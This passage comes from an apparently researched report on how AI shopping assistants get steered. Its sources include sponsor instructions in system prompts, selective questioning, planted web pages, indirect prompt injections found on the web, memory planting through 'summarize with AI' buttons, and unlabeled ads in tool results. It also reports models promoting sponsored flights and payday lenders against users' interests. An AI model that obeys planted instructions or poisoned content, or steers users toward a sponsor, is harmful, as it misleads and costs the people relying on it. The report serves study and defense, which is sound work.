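Maier and colleagues tested what drives these choices in an older model, GPT-3.5, by varying the commission and the user's stated wealth separately. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model seems to have followed the site's stated preference unless the user plainly couldn't afford to pay, and it evidently wasn't calculating how much the site would earn.

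A model that doesn't calculate commissions won't find ways to increase them. But if someone had put an airline on the list, even a very small commission would be enough for the model to send a traveler to a flight at twice the price.

A provider that wants its evaluator to serve users can't rely on instructions alone. In tests by Maier and colleagues, an instruction to act only in the customer's interest lowered GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time under a similar instruction, which is hard to explain. Leaving the sponsors out of the prompt would be safer.

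### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tested what users can do about sponsored recommendations, using ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and an alternative on a similar schedule cost $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. That rate fell to 1.0% when the user's message also asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. For the OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero.

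At the midpoint of those prices, the sponsored flight costs $750 more, so a traveler who always followed the open models' advice would overpay by about $350 on average without the extra request and by less than $10 with it.

Three other requests help to explain why this one worked. The open models' rate was 2.4% when users asked for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and 3.7% when they told the model to disregard any instruction to favor sponsors, but still 20.1% when they asked it to act as an independent travel adviser. The table may not have contributed much, since the request for the cheapest flight did nearly as well without one, but nobody tested a table on its own. Requests seem to work when they set a rule that leaves the model no room to prefer the sponsor.

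Such a rule works for flights, because two seats to Mumbai at similar times are close substitutes. But few people with a bad back want the cheapest acceptable mattress, and a buyer who asks for one leaves the model to decide what is acceptable.

The remedy also works only if the user knows about the request, adds it every time and has a criterion that settles the choice. In the e-book experiment, fewer than one in four people exposed to unlabeled persuasion suspected anything, so most users would have to make the request out of habit. The table can also contain only what the evaluator has found. In this test the model had both flights, but a provider that steers through ranking could keep the cheaper one out of the table. A user who lets a shopping agent buy on its own may not see a table at all.

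Maier and colleagues are more optimistic. They want schools to teach requests like this one, and they expect price-comparison services to limit how much a steered assistant can overcharge, as they did for airfares. The prediction about price comparison is plausible for products with a clear price and few other differences.

### Payday loans

None of this helps people much if they can't shop around. In another test, Wu and colleagues had a user in serious financial trouble ask for advice. The system prompt named some payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, and told the model to promote them when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested them in 0% to 1% of answers, while each of the other nine models did so in at least 60%.

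The results were even worse when Maier and colleagues repeated the test. The ten open models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 answers, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. A program counted these by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it also counted answers that warned against the lenders. The researchers checked 30 answers and estimated that this inflates the total by less than 2%. That sample is too small for such a precise estimate, because even if the program had counted all 30 correctly, its error rate could be nearly 10%. Even then, the true rate of promotion would be very high.

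They didn't try the table request in this test. They argue that someone in financial distress isn't in a position to comparison-shop, and a table of payday lenders would only help her find the least bad one. The protection has to come from the provider or the model itself. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 shows that a model can decline to promote such loans even when its instructions name the lenders.

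### Steering by asking questions

A provider can also steer shoppers through its choice of questions, without interfering with the recommender. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated shoppers. One AI model asks the shopper a single question, the shopper answers honestly, and a separate recommender that isn't told who the sponsor is picks one of two products.

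In one example, headphones get these scores out of 10. The first feature's name is made up, and the sponsor sells pair B.

| | Sound | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Pair B | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose sound makes up 68% of what matters to a shopper, comfort 22% and battery life 10%. The chatbot asks whether she cares more about comfort or battery life. She truthfully answers comfort, and the recommender picks pair B. By Li's formula, which also includes price, pair A is worth 0.760 to her and pair B 0.525.

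Another shopper, one who cares mostly about comfort, might give the same answer and get the same recommendation, and it would be right for her. Someone reading both conversations couldn't tell which shopper got the wrong recommendation.

Across 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. When the instructions told the questioner to ask about the sponsor's main strength and leave out the rival's, the figure rose to 70%. Twelve shoppers ended up worse off and none better off. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform benefits from one product but told the model to remain helpful, had no effect. Mild instructions had a large effect in the flight tests, but the tasks and models were too different to say why the results differed.

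Another AI then judged 20 of the steered conversations. It found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although five were clearly poor choices by Li's formula. When it checked whether the question had covered the main trade-off, it flagged all 20. An auditor who checks only whether the advice fits the conversation would therefore miss this kind of steering. A buyer could protect herself by asking for a table of every feature, which would include the one the question left out.

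Li's shoppers are simulated, and every case involves two products with opposite strengths. The experiment shows that the method can work, but real people might say without being asked that they care about sound.

### What deployed assistants are known to do

All of these results come from systems that researchers built and instructed. They don't show that any AI provider has secretly told its assistant to favor a sponsor.

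The companies' own documents describe a more restrained use of advertising. According to Qiu and Mei, as of May 2026 ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot placed ads below the answer, and Google could also show them within its AI search summaries. OpenAI promises that advertising doesn't influence what ChatGPT writes. Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products, and Anthropic says Claude will stay free of ads. Qiu and Mei found no public record of a company selling space inside the generated text. If these descriptions are accurate, the closest match in the e-book experiment is probably one of the placement groups, where the effect was small.

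A provider that did steer shoppers would have plenty of influence to sell. Iannelli and Ai looked at days when people viewed a product page at a store that an assistant had named. On 44% of those days, they viewed a product from the assistant's answer, compared with 1.5% for products from a similar answer given to someone else.

In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search 117 shopping questions written by real users, running each question three times. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI summaries. The researchers weren't testing for steering, and this isn't evidence of it. But a chatbot that already writes this way could promote a sponsor with little change in tone.

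Their results also show why outsiders would struggle to detect this steering. When the researchers repeated a question, only about 18% of the products ChatGPT named in either answer appeared in both. Different spellings of the same product make this figure somewhat too low. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a certain mattress in 20% of its answers, and a secret instruction raises that to 25%. By a standard calculation, an auditor would need about 1,100 answers with the instruction and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

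She also has no obvious way to get answers without the instruction. She could compare the free version of ChatGPT with a paid one that has no ads, but they may run on different models. OpenAI's interface for software developers can give different results from the public website. When the researchers sent both the same questions at almost the same moment, the two had only 12% of their displayed source sites in common. A tilt towards expensive brands wouldn't prove the instruction existed either, since ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini led people to more expensive clothes in Zac and Gal's experiment without any sponsor. The provider could run a proper comparison far more easily, because it can switch the instruction off and ask the same questions again.

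## Manipulation by sellers and marketplaces

An AI provider that takes no money from sellers can still give biased advice, because sellers write much of what its evaluator reads and marketplaces decide the order in which a shopping agent sees their products. Without the provider's help, a mattress company can tailor its own pages to the evaluator, plant praise on other sites, hide instructions in a page, or secretly add an entry to the assistant's memory of a user. These methods range from ordinary marketing to fraud.

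### Writing for the AI

Companies have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search engines. Doing the same for AI answers is called generative engine optimization (GEO). It can be harmless, such as when a seller states a mattress's firmness in plain words.

Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization" (GEO) in November 2023, in a study that marketers still quote for its finding that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) explains that this gain applies only to a page the model has already been given. Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five web pages for each question and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, with earlier text weighted more heavily, from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%.

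Later tests were mostly disappointing. Martinez reports that in one large benchmark, only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and subject area clearly helped, and gains shrank as more sites adopted the same technique. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), which included the search stage, found that rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 results and cut its final citations by 6%.

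*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) tested common GEO advice on recent systems. Over 90 days, the study collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to commercial questions, mostly about US home internet. Adding a block of frequently asked questions, which GEO advisers often recommend, made no clear difference to how often a page was cited. Pages with a block received 18.1% more citations than pages without one, but popular sites use these blocks more often. Compared with other pages on the same site, pages with a block received 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Summary boxes and author details made no clear difference either.

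Pages whose text closely matched people's questions were cited more often, but page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same site. Whether ChatGPT's own search retrieved the page explained 32%. ChatGPT writes new searches for every answer, so sellers can't easily see which searches they are competing in.

It also named many brands from memory, with no supporting page for about 46% of its brand mentions. Changing the brand names reordered its rankings of products with identical facts. The study used small models through the developer interface, so the figures may differ on the public sites. If they are roughly right, an unknown mattress company can't gain much by honestly improving its own pages, which makes dishonest methods more tempting.

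### Planted pages

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

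It was an easy target because, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, hardly anyone searches for the topic, so a single page could dominate it. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take the title with her own article and failed. Germain thinks his claim had by then gained too much support from other pages, including his BBC article explaining that the claim was false.

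Sellers may find it easiest to plant answers to the narrow questions people ask AI evaluators, which are also the questions where personal advice is most useful. Thousands of pages already discuss the best mattress, so one more would probably have little effect. But there may be few pages about mattresses under $800 for heavy side sleepers with bad backs, and a seller could write one to match that question.

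Germain also found companies doing this in earnest. In one case, the AI's information about a medical product came from a fake study that a company had put online. He cites research in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers about the best product in a category drew on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Chen and Koudas similarly found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations on home internet went to providers' own websites. A company's ranking of itself isn't necessarily false, but people who read only the AI's answer may not see who wrote the ranking, as they could on the page itself.

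For a program that aired on March 15, 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked an industry insider to promote a nonexistent fitness wristband, the Apollo-9. The insider used generative engine optimization (GEO) software, sold openly on a shopping site, which produced AI-written reviews from invented customers and endorsements from invented experts. According to the China Media Project (2026), a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours, and several platforms were doing so three days later.

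The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that one chatbot repeated a claim that the Apollo-9, a fake product, had "quantum-entanglement sensors". Many shoppers would have found that claim ridiculous in an advertisement. Fake reviews are much older than AI, but the ones for the Apollo-9 only had to influence the chatbot's answers.

*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that companies have been using the same method to promote their products. By August, Caixin Global (2026) was describing the risk as growing sharply and extending to investment advice. Fake praise for a real product is harder to expose than a fake product like the Apollo-9, because a buyer misled into ordering a mediocre mattress still receives what they ordered.

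Sellers can manipulate AI evaluators without a website of their own, because anyone can post on Reddit, which supplied 13% of Gemini's citations in Chen and Koudas's main dataset. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines the same weakness in AI systems that research a question at length.

### Hidden instructions

A web page can also contain commands meant for the AI. The model receives the user's request and the page as text, and may mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction it should follow. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the strongest demonstration Martinez found, Nestaas and colleagues used planted text to raise the rate at which AI systems recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, though those systems have since changed.

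*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional servers that confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions. Roughly 1,500 were attempts to manipulate reputations. Many others tried to keep AI systems away from a site's content or to identify them as bots. The number of businesses involved is probably much smaller than the number of instructions, because a few templates account for most of them. One site carried 541 copies of a message declaring the page the authoritative source on its topic.

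These instructions seldom worked. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, smaller models that read pages as plain text obeyed most often, at 8%. The models' task was to summarize a page, so the rate could be different when they choose a product.

In April 2026 Google reported that its scan of the web had found businesses telling AI assistants to promote them over others. Most attempts were unsophisticated. Google's count of malicious instructions, which includes attempts to steal data or damage computers but excludes promotion, rose 32% from November 2025 to February 2026.

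### Planted memories

Some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, such as that she has a bad back. A company that adds a line to those notes could influence the assistant's recommendations to her for months. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were attempting this through website buttons that offer to summarize a page with AI. The button opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

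Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different examples among links in email traffic. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products. Free software for adding such a button is available online, so the method takes little skill.

Microsoft did not publish a success rate, but it reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some attacks it had seen earlier no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft has a commercial reason to publicize the threat, because it sells security software, and one to play it down, because it sells Copilot.

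A buyer who clicks the button in March and asks about mattresses in June is unlikely to connect the two. Microsoft also left the companies' names out of its examples. Planting memories can't hurt a company's reputation with customers who never find out about it.

### A simulated marketplace

A marketplace can sell the positions that shopping agents favor. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated what happens when a marketplace and its sellers both learn by trial and error what makes them the most money. Six sellers offer versions of one product. The buyer's gain from a purchase, called consumer surplus, is the product's quality minus its price:

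| Seller | Quality | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.490 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.445 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.410 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.340 | −0.040 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.320 | −0.120 |

Each round has three steps:

1. The marketplace decides how far its ranking depends on quality and how far on sellers' bids. It also decides who gets a badge and whether to show a decoy, an option meant to make another one look better.
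2. Each seller chooses how much to bid and how heavily to manipulate its product description.
3. The AI gives each product a score and picks one, with higher scores more likely to win.

The score is 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price, plus fixed amounts for the AI's biases. A place in the top three adds 0.90, first place adds another 0.40, and a badge adds 1.20. Manipulating the description adds up to 1.50. After 20,000 rounds, with results averaged over 100 runs, the buyer's position was as follows:

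| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the marketplace ranks by quality) | 0.303 | |
| Only the marketplace | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two separate effects simply added up, the loss would be 17.4%. Affonso concludes that the marketplace and the sellers make each other's exploitation more harmful without communicating. The sellers lose too, with their total profit falling by 21.5%, largely because they compete on bids.

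Manipulation by sellers alone helps the buyer, probably because ranking by quality puts the best product first, where a manipulated description is about twice as effective as in the middle of the list. If every seller manipulates as much as possible, the top seller therefore gains the most. By the published formulas, the surplus would then be about 0.337, close to the 0.333 in the simulation. Affonso's explanation is that better sellers earn more per sale and can afford more manipulation, but manipulation costs nothing in the model's profit formula.

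This protection depends on the marketplace knowing the true quality of everything it sells, but real marketplaces have to rely on ratings and sales figures, which sellers can fake.

Affonso also fixed the ranking rule in advance and let only the sellers learn. Their efforts helped the buyer as long as quality made up at least a third of the ranking score. When bids alone decided the order, the buyer's surplus fell by 69.2%, to about 0.09. She would get 0.137 by picking a product at random, so bad products must have had an advantage. The sellers' incentives don't obviously explain this, because the best seller also earns the most per sale. The size of the drop may be partly due to how the program orders sellers with equal bids.

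### How much depends on position bias

Affonso repeated the simulation with weaker biases, letting both sides learn each time:

| Change to the AI | Loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| None | 37.1% |
| Position bias cut to a third | 24.8% |
| Position bias removed, other biases kept | 13.6% |
| All biases cut to a quarter | 10.6% |
| All biases removed | None |

Removing position bias from Affonso's full model reduces the loss by 63%, to 13.6%. Affonso writes that fixing position bias alone would eliminate nearly 80% of the harm, but that figure is based on the 29.4% loss that position bias produces on its own.

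A bigger problem is that quality barely affects this AI's scores. Without its biases, it scores the best product only 0.054 higher than the worst, so it would buy the best one 17.1% of the time and the worst one 16.2%. The buyer's surplus would be about 0.14, below the 0.191 she gets when everyone exploits the biased AI. The last row of the table therefore shows only that an AI that chooses almost at random is hard to mislead.

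In the baseline, the biases helped the buyer. The AI bought from the best seller 60.6% of the time, mainly because the marketplace had put that seller first and given it a badge. The ACES agents gave much more weight to quality, at least as measured by star ratings. An agent like that would probably lose less when a marketplace sold its top positions.

The 27.0% loss is also hard to interpret. The marketplace earns money only from the winning seller's bid, and no seller bids in that test. By the published formula, it earns nothing no matter what it does, so it gets no feedback to learn from. Its choices were presumably close to arbitrary, which would make the loss a poor measure of what a profit-seeking marketplace would do alone. Without a reliable measure, the simulation can't show how much sellers and the marketplace amplify each other.

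The loss also depends on how the marketplace earns its money. Adding a 10% commission on sales reduced it from 37.1% to 14.3%. Affonso attributes this to sellers having less money for bids. Another likely reason is that the better products in this market cost more, so the marketplace earns more commission by selling them. According to Affonso, real marketplaces typically charge 10% to 30%. The headline result therefore describes an unusual marketplace that earns money only from bids.

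The simulation still supports the narrower conclusion that if an AI favors whatever is listed first, a marketplace that sells the top spot can use that bias against the buyer without any agreement with sellers.

### One target instead of many

A sales pitch that persuades one shopper may annoy another. But Affonso argues that people who use the same AI evaluator are all exposed to its weaknesses, so a seller who finds a weakness can exploit it with all of them.

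Suppose people buy a million mattresses a year and a maker earns $100 on each one it sells. The maker could spend $50,000 developing a trick that raises its chance of a sale by five percentage points wherever the trick works. If it works on 1% of shoppers, it brings in 500 extra sales, which just cover the cost. If it works on an evaluator that handles 30% of purchases, it brings in 15,000 extra sales, worth $1.5 million to the maker. The maker can also test the trick on the evaluator thousands of times before using it, which would be slow and expensive with people.

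Affonso probably overstates how predictable AI evaluators are. ChatGPT's product lists vary a lot when someone repeats a question, and the pages it cites most change over time. Chen and Koudas compared how often it cited different pages of the same site in two-week periods ten weeks apart, and only 14% of the variation was common to both periods. Martinez also reports that different AI systems share few sources. A seller would therefore have to keep finding new tricks for each evaluator.

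Competitors can also copy a trick, which may cancel out the first seller's advantage. Buyers wouldn't necessarily benefit, because every mattress company would then be paying for manipulation and the evaluator would be reading even less honest text. One advantage of a shared evaluator over a million separate shoppers is that its provider can fix a weakness for everyone at once.

### Advertisements that only the AI sees

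Shopping agents often get information from outside tools, such as a hotel search. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. A tool's operator can put advertisements in its results. The agent's answer then determines whether the user hears about the advertised product and whether she learns that it was advertised.

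Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, searched for these advertisements in November 2026. They found evidence of advertising in 579 (0.57%) of the 101,363 tool servers that anyone could connect to. When they sent test queries, 226 servers returned ads. The true number of servers with advertising is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't inspect another 159,724 servers that required credentials.

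Although 173 advertising networks offer to place ads for AI agents, only 10 servers mentioned any of them. Where the researchers could tell who had inserted an ad, it was usually the server's own operator, who typically used a link that earns a commission.

Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many servers changed their ads according to the topic and whether the user wanted to buy something, but didn't change their labeling. ACES agents were less likely to buy products labeled "Sponsored", so an operator has a reason to leave the label off. Some of the links may lead to products that the tool would have listed anyway, so the missing labels don't prove that the recommendations were worse.

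The main ad blocklist for web browsers recognized 4.5% of the ad links. Nearly half of the links start at the operator's own address, and blocking that address would also block the tool's ordinary content. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each paid item carry a separate note with the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad and the link's destination. The user's app could display the note regardless of what the AI model wrote. Nobody has tested this proposal. It relies on operators to declare their own ads, although outsiders could check some declarations against the links.

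### How well defenses work

The most encouraging results concern hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed these instructions only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when given a page with its structure intact, compared with up to 8% when given plain text. The structure helps the model distinguish a stray comment from the main content.

Filters can also catch many crude attacks. In one benchmark that Martinez describes, at least one of two automated checks could detect the attacks in most settings, but some fluent rewrites got past both. Comparing the retrieved documents with one another before ranking them reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80%. However, a stricter filter may also exclude small companies that describe their products honestly.

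None of this helps much against a page that is well written, relevant and false. Comparing several independent sources is sensible, but the Apollo-9's reviews were meant to look independent and came from a single program. An evaluator would need evidence that a reviewer had bought the product, such as a purchase record from the shop.

Microsoft recommends that users protect themselves against planted memories by reviewing what their assistant has stored and deleting entries they don't recognize. Checking recommendations is harder. In Affonso's simulation, the loss falls from 37.1% to 15.1% if buyers ignore the AI half the time and choose the best product themselves, but buyers who can reliably do that have little need for an AI evaluator.

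Consumers could choose an assistant that resists manipulation well if they knew which ones did. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people need comparable evidence of how well assistants resist manipulation before they delegate decisions, and that existing tests don't provide it. One test may let the attacker add a short phrase to a page, while another lets the attacker rewrite all of it, so an assistant can get a better score just because its test was easier.

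## Whether people notice and correct bad AI advice

Shoppers can't easily find out which assistants resist manipulation, but they can still judge the advice itself. Someone whose chatbot recommends the wrong mattress can choose another if she notices that the advice is bad, even if she doesn't know whether a sponsor, a planted page or an honest mistake is to blame. Most people in the e-book experiment failed to notice unlabeled persuasion, but those chatbots rarely stated anything false, and plain errors ought to be easier to catch.

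### Trust and calibration

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, which is called an error of commission, or to fail to act because the machine didn't warn them, which is called an error of omission. For example, a buyer might order a mattress because a chatbot calls it firm, even though reviewers complain that it is soft. She might also miss a safety recall because the chatbot didn't mention it.

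People overrely on AI when they follow advice that is wrong or worse than their own judgment, and underrely on it when they reject advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, treats reliance as appropriate when people can tell good advice from bad and act accordingly.

Average trust doesn't reveal whether people can do this. Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an AI evaluator for advice 100 times, and it is right 70 times and wrong 30 times:

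| | Ana follows | Ana rejects | Ben follows | Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 70 | 0 | 49 | 21 |
| Wrong advice | 0 | 30 | 21 | 9 |

Both follow the advice 70 times, so a consumer survey of stated trust, which measures only something like that total, could report the same level of trust for each of them. But Ana never makes a mistake, while Ben overrelies on the evaluator 21 times and underrelies on it another 21. The gap between how often Ana follows right advice and how often she follows wrong advice is 100 percentage points. Ben's gap is zero, because he follows 70% of the advice whether or not it is right. Ana's trust is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the adviser's reliability.

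### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists studied automation bias in simulated cockpits long before today's chatbots. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people monitor a simulated flight with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events it failed to point out and followed its recommendations when other, fully accurate instruments contradicted them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research of this kind and found that the bias affected experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions didn't prevent it. Their main explanation is that people with several things to do tend to pay less attention to a machine that usually works.

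Other research seemed to show the opposite. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake often avoided it afterwards, even when it was more accurate than a human, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) then found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which is known as algorithm appreciation.

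Differences in circumstances explain much of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, but people asking for a single piece of advice usually haven't seen it make any. The alternative to the algorithm also matters. Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms, but it weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

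People's trust in AI advice also depends on the type of question. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) describes research by Castelo and colleagues in which people trusted algorithms on questions with a checkable answer but resisted them on matters of taste. Longoni and Cian similarly found that people prefer AI for judging practical qualities and other people for judging how enjoyable something is. A mattress buyer might therefore believe what a chatbot says about foam density but ignore its opinion on comfort.

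If this is right, aversion protects buyers from a bad evaluator only when they see its mistakes.

### Wrong answers to puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

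In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. The second experiment added a 30-second time limit for some participants, and the third offered some of them payment for right answers and immediate feedback on each one. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its answers this often:

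| Group | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, time limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Most groups were only slightly better than Ben at telling good advice from bad. The exception was the group that had money at stake and learned after every puzzle whether it had been right. The time limit may have made people less selective, but its effect on the gap could be due to chance.

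The 80% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. People working alone solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so bad advice lowered their accuracy by 14.3 points. But they consulted it in only 52.8% of the cases where it was wrong. If the advice affected only those cases, it lowered accuracy in them by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). In roughly a quarter of them, then, the wrong answer led someone to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved. In most of the others, they would probably have got it wrong anyway.

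Access to the chatbot even helped on balance, although about half its answers were wrong. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is 51.3%, which is better than the 45.8% of people working alone. If the chatbot is right with probability p, having it available pays as long as

25.2 × p > 14.3 × (1 − p)

which means that p must exceed about 0.36. This assumes that people would go on following it at the same rate if it became less reliable. The benefit disappeared in the group with payment and feedback, which solved 63.3% of puzzles with the chatbot available and 64.2% without it.

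Nave sets a higher standard in an interview for Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), where he says a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". Hardly any adviser, human or AI, could meet this standard. The harm from wrong advice is still worth measuring separately from accuracy, because an evaluator that is right 90% of the time could hide a lot of steering in the other 10%.

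People's confidence also rose more than their accuracy did. In the first experiment, people using the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

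The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another 2026 experiment, in which the AI model was usually wrong on the questions people had to answer. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9% with it. They admitted they didn't know 44% of the time without it and only 3% with it. When AI users were paid for accuracy, they still answered only 16% correctly and admitted they didn't know only 8% of the time.

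The researchers chose a bad model to rule out the explanation that participants were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But participants may have assumed the model was as good as the chatbots they normally use, in which case relying on it could still have been sensible. The result does suggest that people can't easily recognize an unreliable AI from its answers.

### The wrong car

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested people on a task closer to a real purchase. They asked 90 people to choose the better of two SUVs for a delivery business, five times. The better SUV had more cargo space with the seats folded down, relative to its length. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either a search engine or a tool that answered questions with GPT-3.5.

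On the first four pairs, people with the AI tool chose correctly 95.3% of the time and people with the search engine 92.3%, not a significant difference. The AI users were also faster, averaging 1.6 minutes compared with 3.4. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI tool tended to give the cargo space with the seats up, making a roomy car look cramped. On this pair, 93% of search users chose correctly, compared with 47% of AI users.

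Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 received a right answer, often because they had worded the question differently, and all chose correctly. On this task, people therefore followed wrong advice as often as right advice. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, even though it was suspiciously small for such a large vehicle.

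AI users later rated their tool about as reliable as search users rated theirs, and they enjoyed using it much more (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10). An AI provider relying on these ratings would not have discovered that its tool had misled half its users.

The models in this study date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would probably get the cargo space right, but it is less clear that people have become better at catching the errors that remain. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention suggests that people have less reason to watch a tool that fails less often. Participants earned the same amount whichever car they chose, so they had little reason to double-check. Search users had no more reason to be careful but still did well, probably because searching required them to open pages and find the numbers themselves. AI users would have had to check the numbers as an extra step.

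### Sounding right

Buyers who don't know the facts might try to judge an answer by how convincing it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), using trivia questions and exam questions on specialist subjects. The 301 participants read an AI's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities.

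*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity. Calibration, in this narrow sense, means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers someone considers 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time. Sensitivity means that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If an adviser is right 70% of the time, a person who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, so, like Ben, she can't tell which 30% to reject.

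A standard measure of calibration sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences according to the size of the groups. Suppose a shopper is 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% sure of another 40, of which half are right. Her calibration error is

0.6 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.18

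Steyvers and colleagues found that people's estimates had much larger errors of this type than the models' own estimates. On the exam questions, people erred mostly by overestimating the AI's accuracy.

Sensitivity here is how often confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The three models scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The models' confidence therefore helped to separate their right answers from their wrong ones, but their explanations conveyed little of this information to readers.

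Longer explanations made people more confident without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for shopping advice because a chatbot can easily write four paragraphs in favor of a mattress, and their length alone may persuade a buyer.

### When following the AI is the better policy

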